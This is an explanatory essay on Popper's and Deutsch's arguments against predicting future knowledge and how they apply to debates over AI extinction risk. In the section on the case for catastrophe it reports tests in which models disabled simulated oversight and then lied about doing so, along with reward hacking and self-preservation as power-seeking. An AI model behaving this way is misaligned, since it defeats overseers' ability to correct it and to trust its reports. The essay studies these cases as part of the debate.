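# The Unpredictability of Future Knowledge as an Argument Against Technological Prophecy

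## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

The argument from the unpredictability of future knowledge comes from the philosophy of history and science. It holds that nobody can predict the course of history, because new ideas and inventions shape it and nobody can know an idea before someone has had it. Karl Popper gave the argument its best-known form in the mid-twentieth century. The physicist David Deutsch later combined it with the claim that people can solve any problem unless the laws of nature make it insoluble. People now draw on both ideas when they debate whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to destroy humanity and whether governments should hold back its development.

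Popper (1902–1994) grew up in Vienna and spent most of his career at the London School of Economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he believed that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, and he argued against historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws that can be used to predict its future. Deutsch works at Oxford and laid the foundations of quantum computation, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor David Deutsch awarded Breakthrough Prize*. Times Higher Education's review of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* notes that he is also a follower of Popper.

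In the podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Joseph Walker asked his guests whether it is legitimate to state a personal probability that AI will cause human extinction. Deutsch thought it was not. He said such a number describes only the contents of somebody's brain, and that the real probability is "unknowable" because the event is subject to vast numbers of unknown future forces. He also disliked how such numbers affect a discussion. If you concede even one in a million, the other person replies that this is far too high for the end of the human race, and that you must now accept any precaution at any cost.

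The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, and that society should go ahead with AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that knowing nothing about an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. He was responding to Cowen, not Deutsch, but his objection also answers other people who reason from ignorance about AI. He put his own probability of human extinction from AI at 33%.

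The objection may not apply to Deutsch, who never said in the conversation with Walker that AI will be fine because nobody can know. He said that people should drop the numbers and argue about what would happen if someone built a particular kind of machine, and he then did so. For example, he doubted that an AI could improve itself at a runaway pace, because better hardware requires experiments, and experiments take time however fast the machine thinks. That reason could be wrong, but it is specific and doesn't rest on ignorance.

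### The basic terms

*Growth of knowledge* means the creation of theories, methods and inventions that nobody had before, so it includes a chemist working out a new theory but not a student learning that theory from a textbook. Deutsch's example in the same conversation is electricity. If you had asked people in 1900 what knowledge the world would need to generate as much electricity as it wanted in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom, which physicists had hardly begun to explore.

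*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. *Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term AGI is loose, which causes confusion. Alexander, writing when GPT-4 was new, thought it "sort of qualifies" as an AGI. Deutsch, talking about the same generation of systems, saw no sign of AGI. He reserves the word for a machine that creates knowledge as people do, and he thinks such a machine would be a person with rights. So when Deutsch compares AI safety to the safety of driverless cars, a matter of setting a standard and letting engineers meet it, he is talking about AI that falls short of AGI in his sense, which includes some systems that others in the dispute already call AGI.

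*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Saying that an AI has "goals" need not imply that it has an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, defines misalignment as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

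*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe of this size. Walker used it for human extinction alone. Others also count outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them, so two people's figures may not measure the same thing. The figures also vary a lot. Shapira puts his at 50% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, while Alexander cited a survey in which the median AI researcher's figure was 5–10%.

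### The argument for catastrophe

Behind most of the high figures is an argument with a fairly standard shape. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version by Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises and a date, 2070. With the first two premises merged, it goes like this:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act very capably in the world, and there are strong incentives to build them.
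2. It is much harder to build such systems with the right goals than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
3. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people.
4. People fail to stop them, and the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
5. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity dies out or never recovers control of its future.

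Carlsmith makes each of his six premises conditional on the ones before it. To get a p(doom) from the argument, you estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiply the estimates. Someone who gave each premise 80% would get 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%, for catastrophe by this route.

Engineers can usually make machines do what they want, but alignment is said to be hard because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing in their goals line by line. Training can produce behavior the developers did not intend. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its trainers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. That reward did not accurately measure what the trainers wanted, but a system can learn the wrong behavior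 even when the reward is accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The worry is that a system that can outplan its operators could make the same kind of error as the Lego stacker. Thorstad doubts that the examples carry over. He argues that they mostly involve very simple systems, while a language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge understands what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

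This shows that the model can tell what people would find monstrous, but it shows much less about what a system would do when carrying out a task rather than answering a question about one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so when confronted. These tests show that a good grasp of human morals doesn't guarantee good conduct. However, the instruction pushed the models toward this behavior, so the tests don't show that a model would do the same without it.

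The usual reason for expecting a misaligned AI system to seek power is that some things are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives self-preservation as an example, since an AI that no longer exists cannot achieve any objective. Money, computing power and influence are similarly useful. On this account, the system need not hate people or want to dominate them to act against them. It is enough that they are in its way or control something that would help it.

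Thorstad's main objection is that showing power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this.

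He seems right that there is a gap, but how reassuring it is depends on whether an AI will have anything like the scruples that fill it in his own case, which is what the two sides disagree about. So much still depends on the claim that alignment is hard. The usefulness of power is not very frightening if training reliably produces systems that care about people roughly as much as a decent person does, but if it doesn't, the bank robbery comparison no longer helps.

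*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found that some pessimists argue from the gap in intelligence that people could not stop such a system. In their view, a far more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so people could neither control it nor bargain with it. The more common pessimistic argument, which the study traced to twelve speakers, was that an AI with misaligned goals would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, leading to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, however, that some experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time, or think that AI will never have the abilities needed. Loss of control would also require people to deploy the system somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm.

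*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competing states will want AI that serves their own interests, and that states that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. This could lead to catastrophe even if every AI system does what its owners want. On the risk of misaligned AI systems seeking power, the paper cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

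That conclusion is modest, and a follower of Popper might ask whether anyone is entitled to a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about loss of control because they disagree about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it. All of this depends partly on knowledge that nobody has yet, including better alignment methods and whatever inventions would turn today's systems into superintelligence.

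### Known, solved, or slowed down

This dispute matters outside philosophy largely because AI is advancing. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may take over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced systems. He opposes a full pause. The AI safety expert David Krueger goes further in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, calling for an end to the race to superintelligence, with governments as the main enforcers.

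Support for such limits is uneven. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported that in September major developers backed Amodei's first call for a slower pace, while policymakers were divided. By December, his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

People who argue about these limits often confuse three questions, one of which is whether the future can be known. Popper argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge. Deutsch builds on this when he separates prediction, which rests on what people know now, from prophecy, which claims to know what they cannot know yet. If they are right, confident forecasts of doom and confident forecasts that all will be well are equally hard to justify.

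Deutsch's optimism is a separate claim, about whether problems can be solved. Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* quotes him defining it as the view that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that reason and science can attain that knowledge. Applied to AI, this would mean that the alignment problem has a solution unless a law of nature forbids one. Carlsmith argues that misaligned systems will be easier to build than aligned ones, and that somebody may use one before anybody finds the solution. This could happen even if alignment is possible, because Deutsch's optimism, taken as a claim about what people can eventually learn, does not imply that the solution will come first.

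The third question is whether caution helps in practice. A slower pace might give researchers time to find mistakes while they are still small. It might also delay the knowledge that would fix them, or hand the lead to someone more careless. Answering either of the other two questions does not settle this one. Popper thought that social planners could not foresee the consequences of their actions, and concluded that they should pursue one specific goal at a time so that they could spot and correct bad effects. Cowen started from much the same premise but concluded that society should go ahead with AI. Amodei is something of an optimist about solutions, since he believes AI can be built safely, but he still wants to slow down. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe at 33%, so he thinks humanity will probably survive. He can worry about catastrophe without predicting it, just as a homeowner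 can buy insurance without predicting a fire.

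## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper had worked out the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, and he first published the work as three articles in 1944 and 1945. In a preface to the 1957 book edition, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he admitted that he had shown historicism to be a poor method that bears no fruit, but had not refuted it. He wrote that he had since found a refutation, which showed "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the future course of history.

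### What Popper was arguing against

According to McDonough's *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (2021), Popper counted Plato, Hegel, Marx and Oswald Spengler among the chief historicists. Marx, the clearest case, held that feudalism must give way to capitalism, capitalism to socialism and socialism to communism, without skipping a step, much as a seed turns into a shoot and then a stem. He compared his discovery of the law behind this sequence to Newton's discovery of the laws of motion. O'Hear notes in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2010) that people who believed they had such a law also believed it justified large-scale political action to remove obstacles to the course of history, and Popper wanted to take that justification away from them.

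Historicists reasoned that if astronomers can predict eclipses, a science of society should be able to predict revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper answered that most scientific predictions are conditional, with the form "if X happens, Y will happen". A physicist can predict that water will boil if you heat it enough without knowing whether you will heat it. An unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, also requires establishing that the conditions hold, and over long periods this works only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system meets these requirements because so much empty space surrounds it, but society does not, because it keeps changing and does not repeat itself.

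Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds wherever its conditions hold, whereas a trend is only a fact about what has been happening in some place over some period, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. He accepted that trends exist and are useful to notice, but argued that a trend itself needs explaining, so nobody can base an unconditional prediction on the trend alone.

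These objections count only against the method historicists actually used. Popper meant the argument in the preface to show that no better method could predict history either.

### The five statements

The argument goes like this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, the future growth of scientific knowledge.
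3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of historical development that would do for history what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. So historicists have misconceived their basic aim, and historicism collapses.

The claim that knowledge influences history is an ordinary factual one, which McDonough illustrates with the discovery of antibiotics. Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions would have to accept the claim, since by-products can have effects.

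Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He found this claim convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

From these two premises Popper concluded that the course of history is unpredictable. McDonough illustrates the step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population trends and limited resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population. Popper's last two statements add no new evidence but extend the conclusion from particular predictions to the idea of a predictive science of history, and then to the historicists who hoped to build one.

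Immediately after stating the argument, Popper said that it still allows economists and other social scientists to predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that specified tax cuts, in a specified economy and barring catastrophes, will lead to growth of 2–3% over the next year. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

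This limit matters more than Popper's brisk tone suggests. With it, the third statement rules out a forecast only to the extent that the event in question depends on new knowledge, which has to be judged case by case. Without it, the statement would seem to rule out every forecast about history.

A mathematician might expect somebody to prove or disprove a famous conjecture within ten years, even though neither she nor, as far as she knows, anyone else has a proof yet. Her forecast is about the growth of knowledge, so if Popper's second statement is true without qualification, she cannot have a rational basis for it. Yet if she has watched her colleagues prove one special case after another, her forecast seems quite sensible. Either Popper's statement needs qualifying or she is wrong to think her forecast has a rational basis.

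### The proof about predictors

Popper conceded that his remark about today and tomorrow was not a logical proof. He said he had given a proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He had published a version in 1950 in the two-part article "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". The fuller version came out in 1982 in *The Open Universe*.

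Popper's proof was originally about physics. Scientific determinism, as he used the term, is the view that someone with the laws of nature and a precise enough description of the present world could calculate any future event as exactly as they liked. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, quotes Popper's description of a predictor that knows all the universal laws and can do all the relevant calculations, but is a physical thing and part of the system it has to predict. People often picture the predictor instead as a demon looking at the universe from outside.

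In outline, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that such a predictor exists, and ask it what result it will reach at some later time.
2. To work this out, it needs a full description of its own present state. Storing that description changes its state, so the description is already out of date.
3. Its calculation is also one of the activities it has to predict, so it has to forecast its own forecasting.
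4. It therefore completes the answer only when the event has already happened, which is too late for a prediction.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in the 1950 article, two of them roughly of this kind. They object that these two depend on practical limits on how much information a machine can hold about itself and how accurate that information can be. A determinist can reply that a better machine would not have those limits.

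The remaining argument uses a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that a consistent formal system able to do ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it will later be able to determine if the information it then holds is consistent. Because the computer cannot settle the question of consistency, he argued, it cannot predict what will happen when the question comes up. Rummens and Cuypers reply with the example of a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which anyone, including the computer, can predict. They add that Popper himself seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

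Other writers have since reached a similar conclusion with tidier arguments. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* gives one based on speed. If a computer could predict a result before the fastest possible program for reaching it had finished, the prediction would itself be a faster way of reaching that result, which is a contradiction. So there are some results that the computer cannot get early.

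David Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves that no physical computer is predictable to itself. The idea is that a computer asked whether its answer to that same question will be "no" cannot answer correctly, because both "yes" and "no" would be wrong.

*Undecidability everywhere?* credits Popper with having considered these issues in the 1940s and uses the halting problem, a famous result of Alan Turing's. Suppose you had a program that could tell you whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. You could then write a second program that runs the first to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The first program is wrong about the second, so no program can get every case right.

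These results are sound, but they are weaker than what Popper needed. They show that every predictor will get some question about itself wrong or answer it too late, but not that it will get every such question wrong. A machine set to print the number 7 at noon, for example, can print at eleven o'clock that it will do so. For his second statement to count against every forecast of new knowledge, Popper needs something close to the claim that no predictor can predict any of its own future results, which the example shows is false. Nothing in the theorems suggests that the mathematician's question is one that a predictor must get wrong or answer too late.

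### From one predictor to a society

History is made by many people, so Popper had to extend his proof from a single predictor to a society. He argued that because the proof was purely logical, it applied to predictors of any complexity, including a society of interacting predictors. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

Takács's account of the 1950 article gives the reason for treating a society as one big predictor. Suppose one predictor is forecasting the behavior of another system, and the system finds out about the forecast. What the system does then depends partly on what the predictor does, so the two have become a single system and the predictor must predict itself. The mathematician therefore can't avoid this problem by asking a colleague to forecast her work if she is going to talk to him about it.

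Wolpert reached a related result in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*. Even in a finite, classical universe without chaos, no two scientists can both be infallible in their calculations about that universe. Adding more scientists doesn't remove the limit. But the proof has the same weakness for many predictors as for one. It shows only that a society cannot predict everything it will come to know, so the society may still be able to predict some of it.

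### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a simpler version of the argument, without machines or theorems, in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), where he was attacking the idea that social scientists can discover laws that predict human affairs. He imagined two people in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and perhaps the axle, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it in the next ten years.

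MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires having the concept. If a mathematician could say today exactly how the proof of a conjecture will go, the conjecture would already be settled. Unlike the theorems about predictors, this argument applies to every discovery of the relevant kind, not just to some awkward question.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that this is only a play on words. On this reading, Popper has simply defined future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody knows any of it now only because of the definition. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains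 any such questions. Even an admirer can read Popper this way. The publisher Routledge quotes a 2005 comment by Samuel Brittan, who thought the book had put an end to futurology because what happens next will depend on things that people "by definition" don't know yet.

The critic is right that Popper needed a further premise, that important discoveries are still to come, and that no definition supplies it. But the premise is very safe, since the Mises Wire article itself grants that people have often learned things nobody anticipated and will probably go on doing so. Together, the definition and the premise imply that some of the things that will shape the future are missing from every forecast anyone could make today, and that forecasters have no way to look them up. Popper's conclusion therefore holds, although he was wrong to think that logic alone established it.

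It is less clear how much of a forecast this gap undermines, since that depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting.

### Forecasters inside and outside

Popper's argument is about people predicting their own discoveries. Rummens and Cuypers hold that if the universe is deterministic, an observer outside it could in principle predict everything that happens, including every discovery, but no observer inside it could.

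They explain the difference with a voter. Someone must predict whether this voter will choose 0 or 1 in a referendum, and write the prediction on a slip of paper beforehand. The voter sees the slip and always does the opposite. If *P* is the prediction and *A* is the action, a correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the voter guarantees that *A* = not-*P*. No value of *P* satisfies both. Neither more information about the voter's brain nor a faster computer would help. The voter does not need free will, because a very simple machine could play his part. Takács describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. A superintelligent predictor must press a button at 11:59 to say which bulb will be lit at noon, and a small circuit in the box then lights the other one.

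The trouble arises because the voter sees the prediction. A prediction sealed in an envelope can be right. Takács thinks this explanation misses a deeper problem, which is that the predictor still cannot work out in advance what it will itself compute. She also draws on Victor Gijsbers, who argued in 2023 that the root of the paradox is Turing's halting problem. On his view, even a disembodied observer outside the universe would fail if it reached its predictions by a step-by-step procedure that something inside the universe could also carry out. Rummens published a reply in 2024.

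Popper also took the paradox as evidence that the universe is not deterministic. Rummens and Cuypers disagree, since everything the voter and the predictor do could be fully determined. Their view seems stronger. A forecast can fail because the forecaster is part of the world being forecast, even if only one future was ever possible.

Historical forecasting does not depend on how either dispute is resolved, because no forecaster is outside the society being forecast, and other people read the forecasts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where capitalism was weak and change their practices to prevent the revolution. Marx's theory did not account for the new knowledge that his own book provided.

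Still, someone within a society can be a kind of outsider. Suppose a second mathematician already has a proof and has put it in a drawer. He can predict in full detail what the first will learn once the proof is published. This doesn't help a society predict its own future knowledge, because one of its members already has the proof. But it does mean Popper's claim should be about what nobody has yet discovered, not what a particular person or group has yet to find out.

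### What is in a forecast

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could not predict the invention of the wheel because describing the wheel meant inventing it. If he had said only that somebody would find a better way to move heavy loads, he would have invented nothing and might well have been right. Similarly, the Mises Wire article mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted the general idea of television without understanding how to make a television set.

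The mathematician's forecast is of this sort. She predicts that somebody will settle the conjecture and roughly when, but not how. She could even guess whether it will be proved or disproved. A conjecture is already a clear statement, so in a sense she knows what the new theorem will be and lacks only the proof. MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out either the forecast or the guess.

Popper would probably ask a forecaster who expects mathematicians to settle a conjecture what her forecast is based on. If she answers that they have settled most conjectures of this kind within a few decades, she is relying on a trend, and he would tell her that a trend can end. She would do better to explain why she expects success. Perhaps a method that has worked on easier cases appears to extend to this one. Her forecast is then that mathematicians will settle the conjecture if the method extends and enough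 people keep working on it. Popper had no objection to conditional forecasts like this.

But if she knew for certain that the method extends, she would be most of the way to a proof. Some of her uncertainty about the content of the discovery therefore carries over to the date. When the remaining work is routine, the date hardly depends on new ideas, but when the problem needs an idea nobody has had, her estimate is much less reliable. It is logically possible to predict the date of a discovery without predicting its content, but the two are not completely independent.

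People may also know that a discovery is coming and still know little about what it will lead to. If all that matters about a conjecture is whether it is true, mathematicians can work out the consequences before it is proved, using theorems that begin "if the conjecture is true, then...". They can't do this if what matters is a new technique in the proof that people will use elsewhere. Deutsch's example about electricity and the uranium atom raises the same problem. A person in 1900 could have predicted that the world would find new sources of power without foreseeing anything about nuclear weapons.

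### Certain and probable forecasts

Popper set out to refute scientific determinism, the claim that every event can be predicted with any degree of precision. A single event that cannot be predicted this precisely would refute it. Wolpert's results also concern predictions that are guaranteed to be correct. Forecasters who never claimed to be infallible can therefore accept both arguments and continue to make forecasts.

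The mathematician escapes the contradiction when she says there is a 70% chance of a result within ten years, because both outcomes are consistent with what she said. Similarly, Takács's box of bulbs makes the predictor wrong every time if the predictor has to name a color, but a predictor that may give probabilities can assign 50% to each bulb, and then nothing the box does will contradict it.

A forecast of 50% for each bulb avoids contradiction but is uninformative. Avoiding contradiction doesn't show that a probability has any basis, so the mathematician still has to justify saying 70% rather than 40%. People do assign probabilities to unproved theorems, but whether they are entitled to is disputed. Popper's second statement says that no rational method can predict the growth of knowledge. If forecasting a probability counts as predicting, that would rule out rational probabilities as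 well as certainties. His proof about predictors doesn't support so strong a claim. An argument that probabilities for future discoveries are illegitimate would need other grounds.

### Events that new knowledge may not change

The step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history is also flawed. If knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict future knowledge, then nobody can predict the whole course of history, but someone might still predict part of it. The Mises Wire article raises this objection to Popper's use of the argument against Marx, suggesting that we might be unable to know all the important developments to come and still know that capitalism is doomed.

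The article says that Popper has an obvious rejoinder, but leaves readers to work out what it is and why it fails. Presumably the rejoinder is that people might learn something that saves capitalism. McDonough states the general version, that unforeseeable advances in knowledge might thwart any prediction about human development.

The word "might" makes this claim hard to deny, but also weak. New knowledge might thwart even a forecast that the mathematician will be ten years older in ten years' time, given strange enough discoveries about aging, but nobody would give up the forecast for that reason. If she predicts that nobody will use the new proof to break a widely used code, her prediction is much more vulnerable, because one clever idea could make it wrong. Malthus's forecast of famine was vulnerable in the same way, because people had every reason to try to prevent famine and many possible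 ways of doing so.

So the useful question about a forecast is how easily new knowledge could overturn it. That depends on whether people have the motive and means to look for that knowledge, are likely to find it soon enough, and will use it. Popper's argument doesn't settle any of this. It also gives no reason to think that new knowledge will make things better than the forecast. The argument applies equally to Marx, who predicted a revolution he welcomed, and to Malthus, who predicted a famine he dreaded.

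### The version that survives

Philosophers have debated Popper's argument for decades. In 1978 Peter Urbach asked in the title of an article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid, and in 1985 he published "Good and Bad Arguments against Historicism". McDonough thinks that Popper's argument succeeds against Marx, who claimed to have a scientific theory, but fails against Spengler, who claimed to grasp the fate of civilizations by intuition. Popper's second statement concerns only what people can predict by rational or scientific methods, so it doesn't apply to a prophet who doesn't claim to use them. This seems correct, though such a prophet still has to give other people some reason to believe him.

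The argument may also contain a weak historicism of its own. It assumes that knowledge will keep growing and shaping events, which Popper thought extremely likely on the evidence of the past, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But that is a forecast about the general direction of history, based on a trend. Popper could avoid this problem by claiming only that if people go on making discoveries that matter, they cannot predict the history that results. The argument would then no longer be a strictly logical refutation, because applying it requires a factual premise, though hardly anybody in the dispute over AI would reject that premise.

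The surviving version of the argument is therefore narrower than the one in the preface. If people are going to make important discoveries, nobody in their society can know the full content of those discoveries beforehand, so nobody can reliably predict the events that depend on it. MacIntyre's example of the wheel is enough to establish this. The theorems about predictors support a different conclusion, that no amount of computing power would let a society predict its own future infallibly.

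Anyone who uses the surviving version against a particular forecast has to show that the forecast depends on what some future discovery will contain, not just that there will be discoveries. The mathematician can still expect an answer within ten years, and Popper's argument begins to count against her only when she predicts how the proof will work or what people will do with it.

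## Deutsch's case that problems are soluble and precaution is dangerous

Popper's argument counts against a forecast only if the forecast depends on the content of a future discovery, and Popper gave no general way to tell when it does. Deutsch offers one in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He accepts a forecast as a prediction if it follows from a good explanation of how something works. If what it forecasts depends on knowledge nobody has created yet, he calls it a prophecy, however careful the calculations behind it. He also argues that people can solve any problem unless the laws of nature forbid a solution, and that avoiding everything not known to be safe is dangerous.

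### Energy in 1900

In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch extends his example of the forecaster in 1900 who could not have foreseen nuclear power. If someone had magically told her that the world would have it by mid-century, she might have concluded that people would then burn much less fossil fuel, so carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere and cause global warming. She would have been wrong, because she did not know that an environmental movement would stigmatize nuclear energy.

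So even a complete list of future inventions would not be enough for a forecast. What people do with an invention depends on their moral and political ideas, which Deutsch also counts as part of the growth of knowledge. He includes mistaken ideas, since he agrees with Popper that false theories can contain knowledge. The argument holds even if cost, rather than the movement, was the main thing that held nuclear power back, because the forecaster wouldn't have known the cost either.

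### Warnings that Deutsch accepts

Deutsch admits that nobody can be certain which future events new knowledge will affect. Even a forecast of Mars's orbit assumes that nothing will interfere, but people might one day learn how to move the planet and decide to do it. He still counts the forecast as a prediction, because he can explain why human knowledge would affect Mars only after extreme changes in the human condition.

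The atmosphere is different, because people are already changing it. According to Deutsch, our best theories imply that they will change it more, and the rival theories have failed under criticism. He therefore accepts this prediction and concludes that people should create the knowledge to change the atmosphere in the way they want. He told Horgan that geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) should come first, then reducing the effects on people, and only then cutting carbon dioxide emissions, which is the usual response.

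The prediction is fairly vague, though. It would come true if warming continued, but also if engineers found a way to cool the planet, since people would be affecting the atmosphere more in both cases. A forecast of three degrees of warming by 2100 is much more specific, and whether it comes true depends on what people invent in the meantime. On Deutsch's terms, it would need a condition such as "unless people find a way to prevent it".

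Deutsch also praised a book that asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984 and answered that it would not. He told Walker that people vilified its author as arrogant, and that the author was wrong by only five years, though the union broke up in 1991, seven years after 1984. The collapse of a whole society depends on what millions of people come to think, so a strict ban on forecasting history would have excluded the book. It passes Deutsch's test because its author explained why the Soviet system could not last, so forecasts of doom can also count as predictions if their explanations are good enough.

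Deutsch has not always kept to the distinction. Walker asked him about a passage in his book where he seemed to promise immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had said it would happen within a given time, that was a prophecy and he was wrong, but that he could report it as his own conjecture. He bases the conjecture on the fact that nothing in biology suggests a law of physics that limits how long people can live. That is a good reason to think a cure for aging is possible, but it is almost no help in predicting when somebody will find one.

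### What makes an explanation good

A good explanation, in Deutsch's sense, is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter, who must spend part of each year in the underworld. This explanation is easy to vary, because another god with another grief would account for winter just as well.

Astronomers instead explain the seasons by the tilt of the earth's axis. As *The Beginning of Infinity* points out, people first proposed the tilt to explain why the sun's height in the sky changes over the year. With a little knowledge of heat and spinning bodies, the same theory explains why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, why the tropics have none, and why the sun shines at midnight in polar summers. Nobody can adjust the theory to change one of these results without spoiling the others.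 *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* gives an even more rigid example, the theory of gluons, which are the particles that bind quarks together. The theory has eight gluons, and removing one makes it predict negative probabilities for some events.

Deutsch gave Walker an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written around 1870, when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land, and that there are far more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North, so there must be a southern continent. Deutsch admires this because Verne was explaining the icebergs, not just assuming a continent was there because there are continents elsewhere. But Verne, unlike a forecaster of human affairs, didn't have to allow for other people's future ideas, because the continent was there whatever anyone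 thought about it.

Walker asked by what standard an explanation is hard to vary. Deutsch answered that people have proposed rival explanations and refuted both the rivals and their assumptions. A believer in a flat earth could say that light bends in a way that makes the earth look round, but this would ruin many other explanations without replacing them. Such a theory might still be true, but Deutsch replied that he won't step into motorway traffic just because the cars might be a hologram.

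Nobody can apply this standard mechanically, because it depends on which rival explanations people have thought of and how good their criticisms were. So two people who disagree about an explanation will also disagree about whether the forecast drawn from it is a prediction or a prophecy, and neither can settle the matter by calling the forecast a prophecy.

### The europium shortage

When color television was becoming popular in the 1970s, a colleague told Deutsch that it had no future. The screens needed europium, a rare element, to produce red light. According to *The Beginning of Infinity*, the colleague said the planet's known reserves would be enough for only a few hundred million more sets, after which everyone would have to go back to black and white. Times Higher Education adds that he feared society would split into those who could afford color television and those who could not.

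Deutsch asked the colleague how he knew that nobody would find more europium, and the colleague asked how Deutsch knew that somebody would. Deutsch then asked how he knew that nobody could build a color tube without europium. The colleague said it was a miracle that even one element had the necessary properties. Manufacturers eventually moved to liquid-crystal screens, which do not use that kind of tube.

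The colleague's arithmetic may have been correct. If manufacturers had kept making the same tubes and nobody had found more europium, it would have run out. He was wrong to predict the shortage unconditionally. Deutsch did not claim to know that a substitute would be found, and he did not need to, because he was only denying that his colleague knew none would be.

But we can't tell from one success how often substitutes arrive in time, and the worst outcome in this case was black-and-white television. Scarce elements also remained a worry after flat screens arrived. Stevenson reports in *Endangered elements* that the long-term supply of key elements in many high-tech devices is under threat, though he questions whether disaster is really coming. This wouldn't surprise Deutsch, who thinks that solving one problem creates the next.

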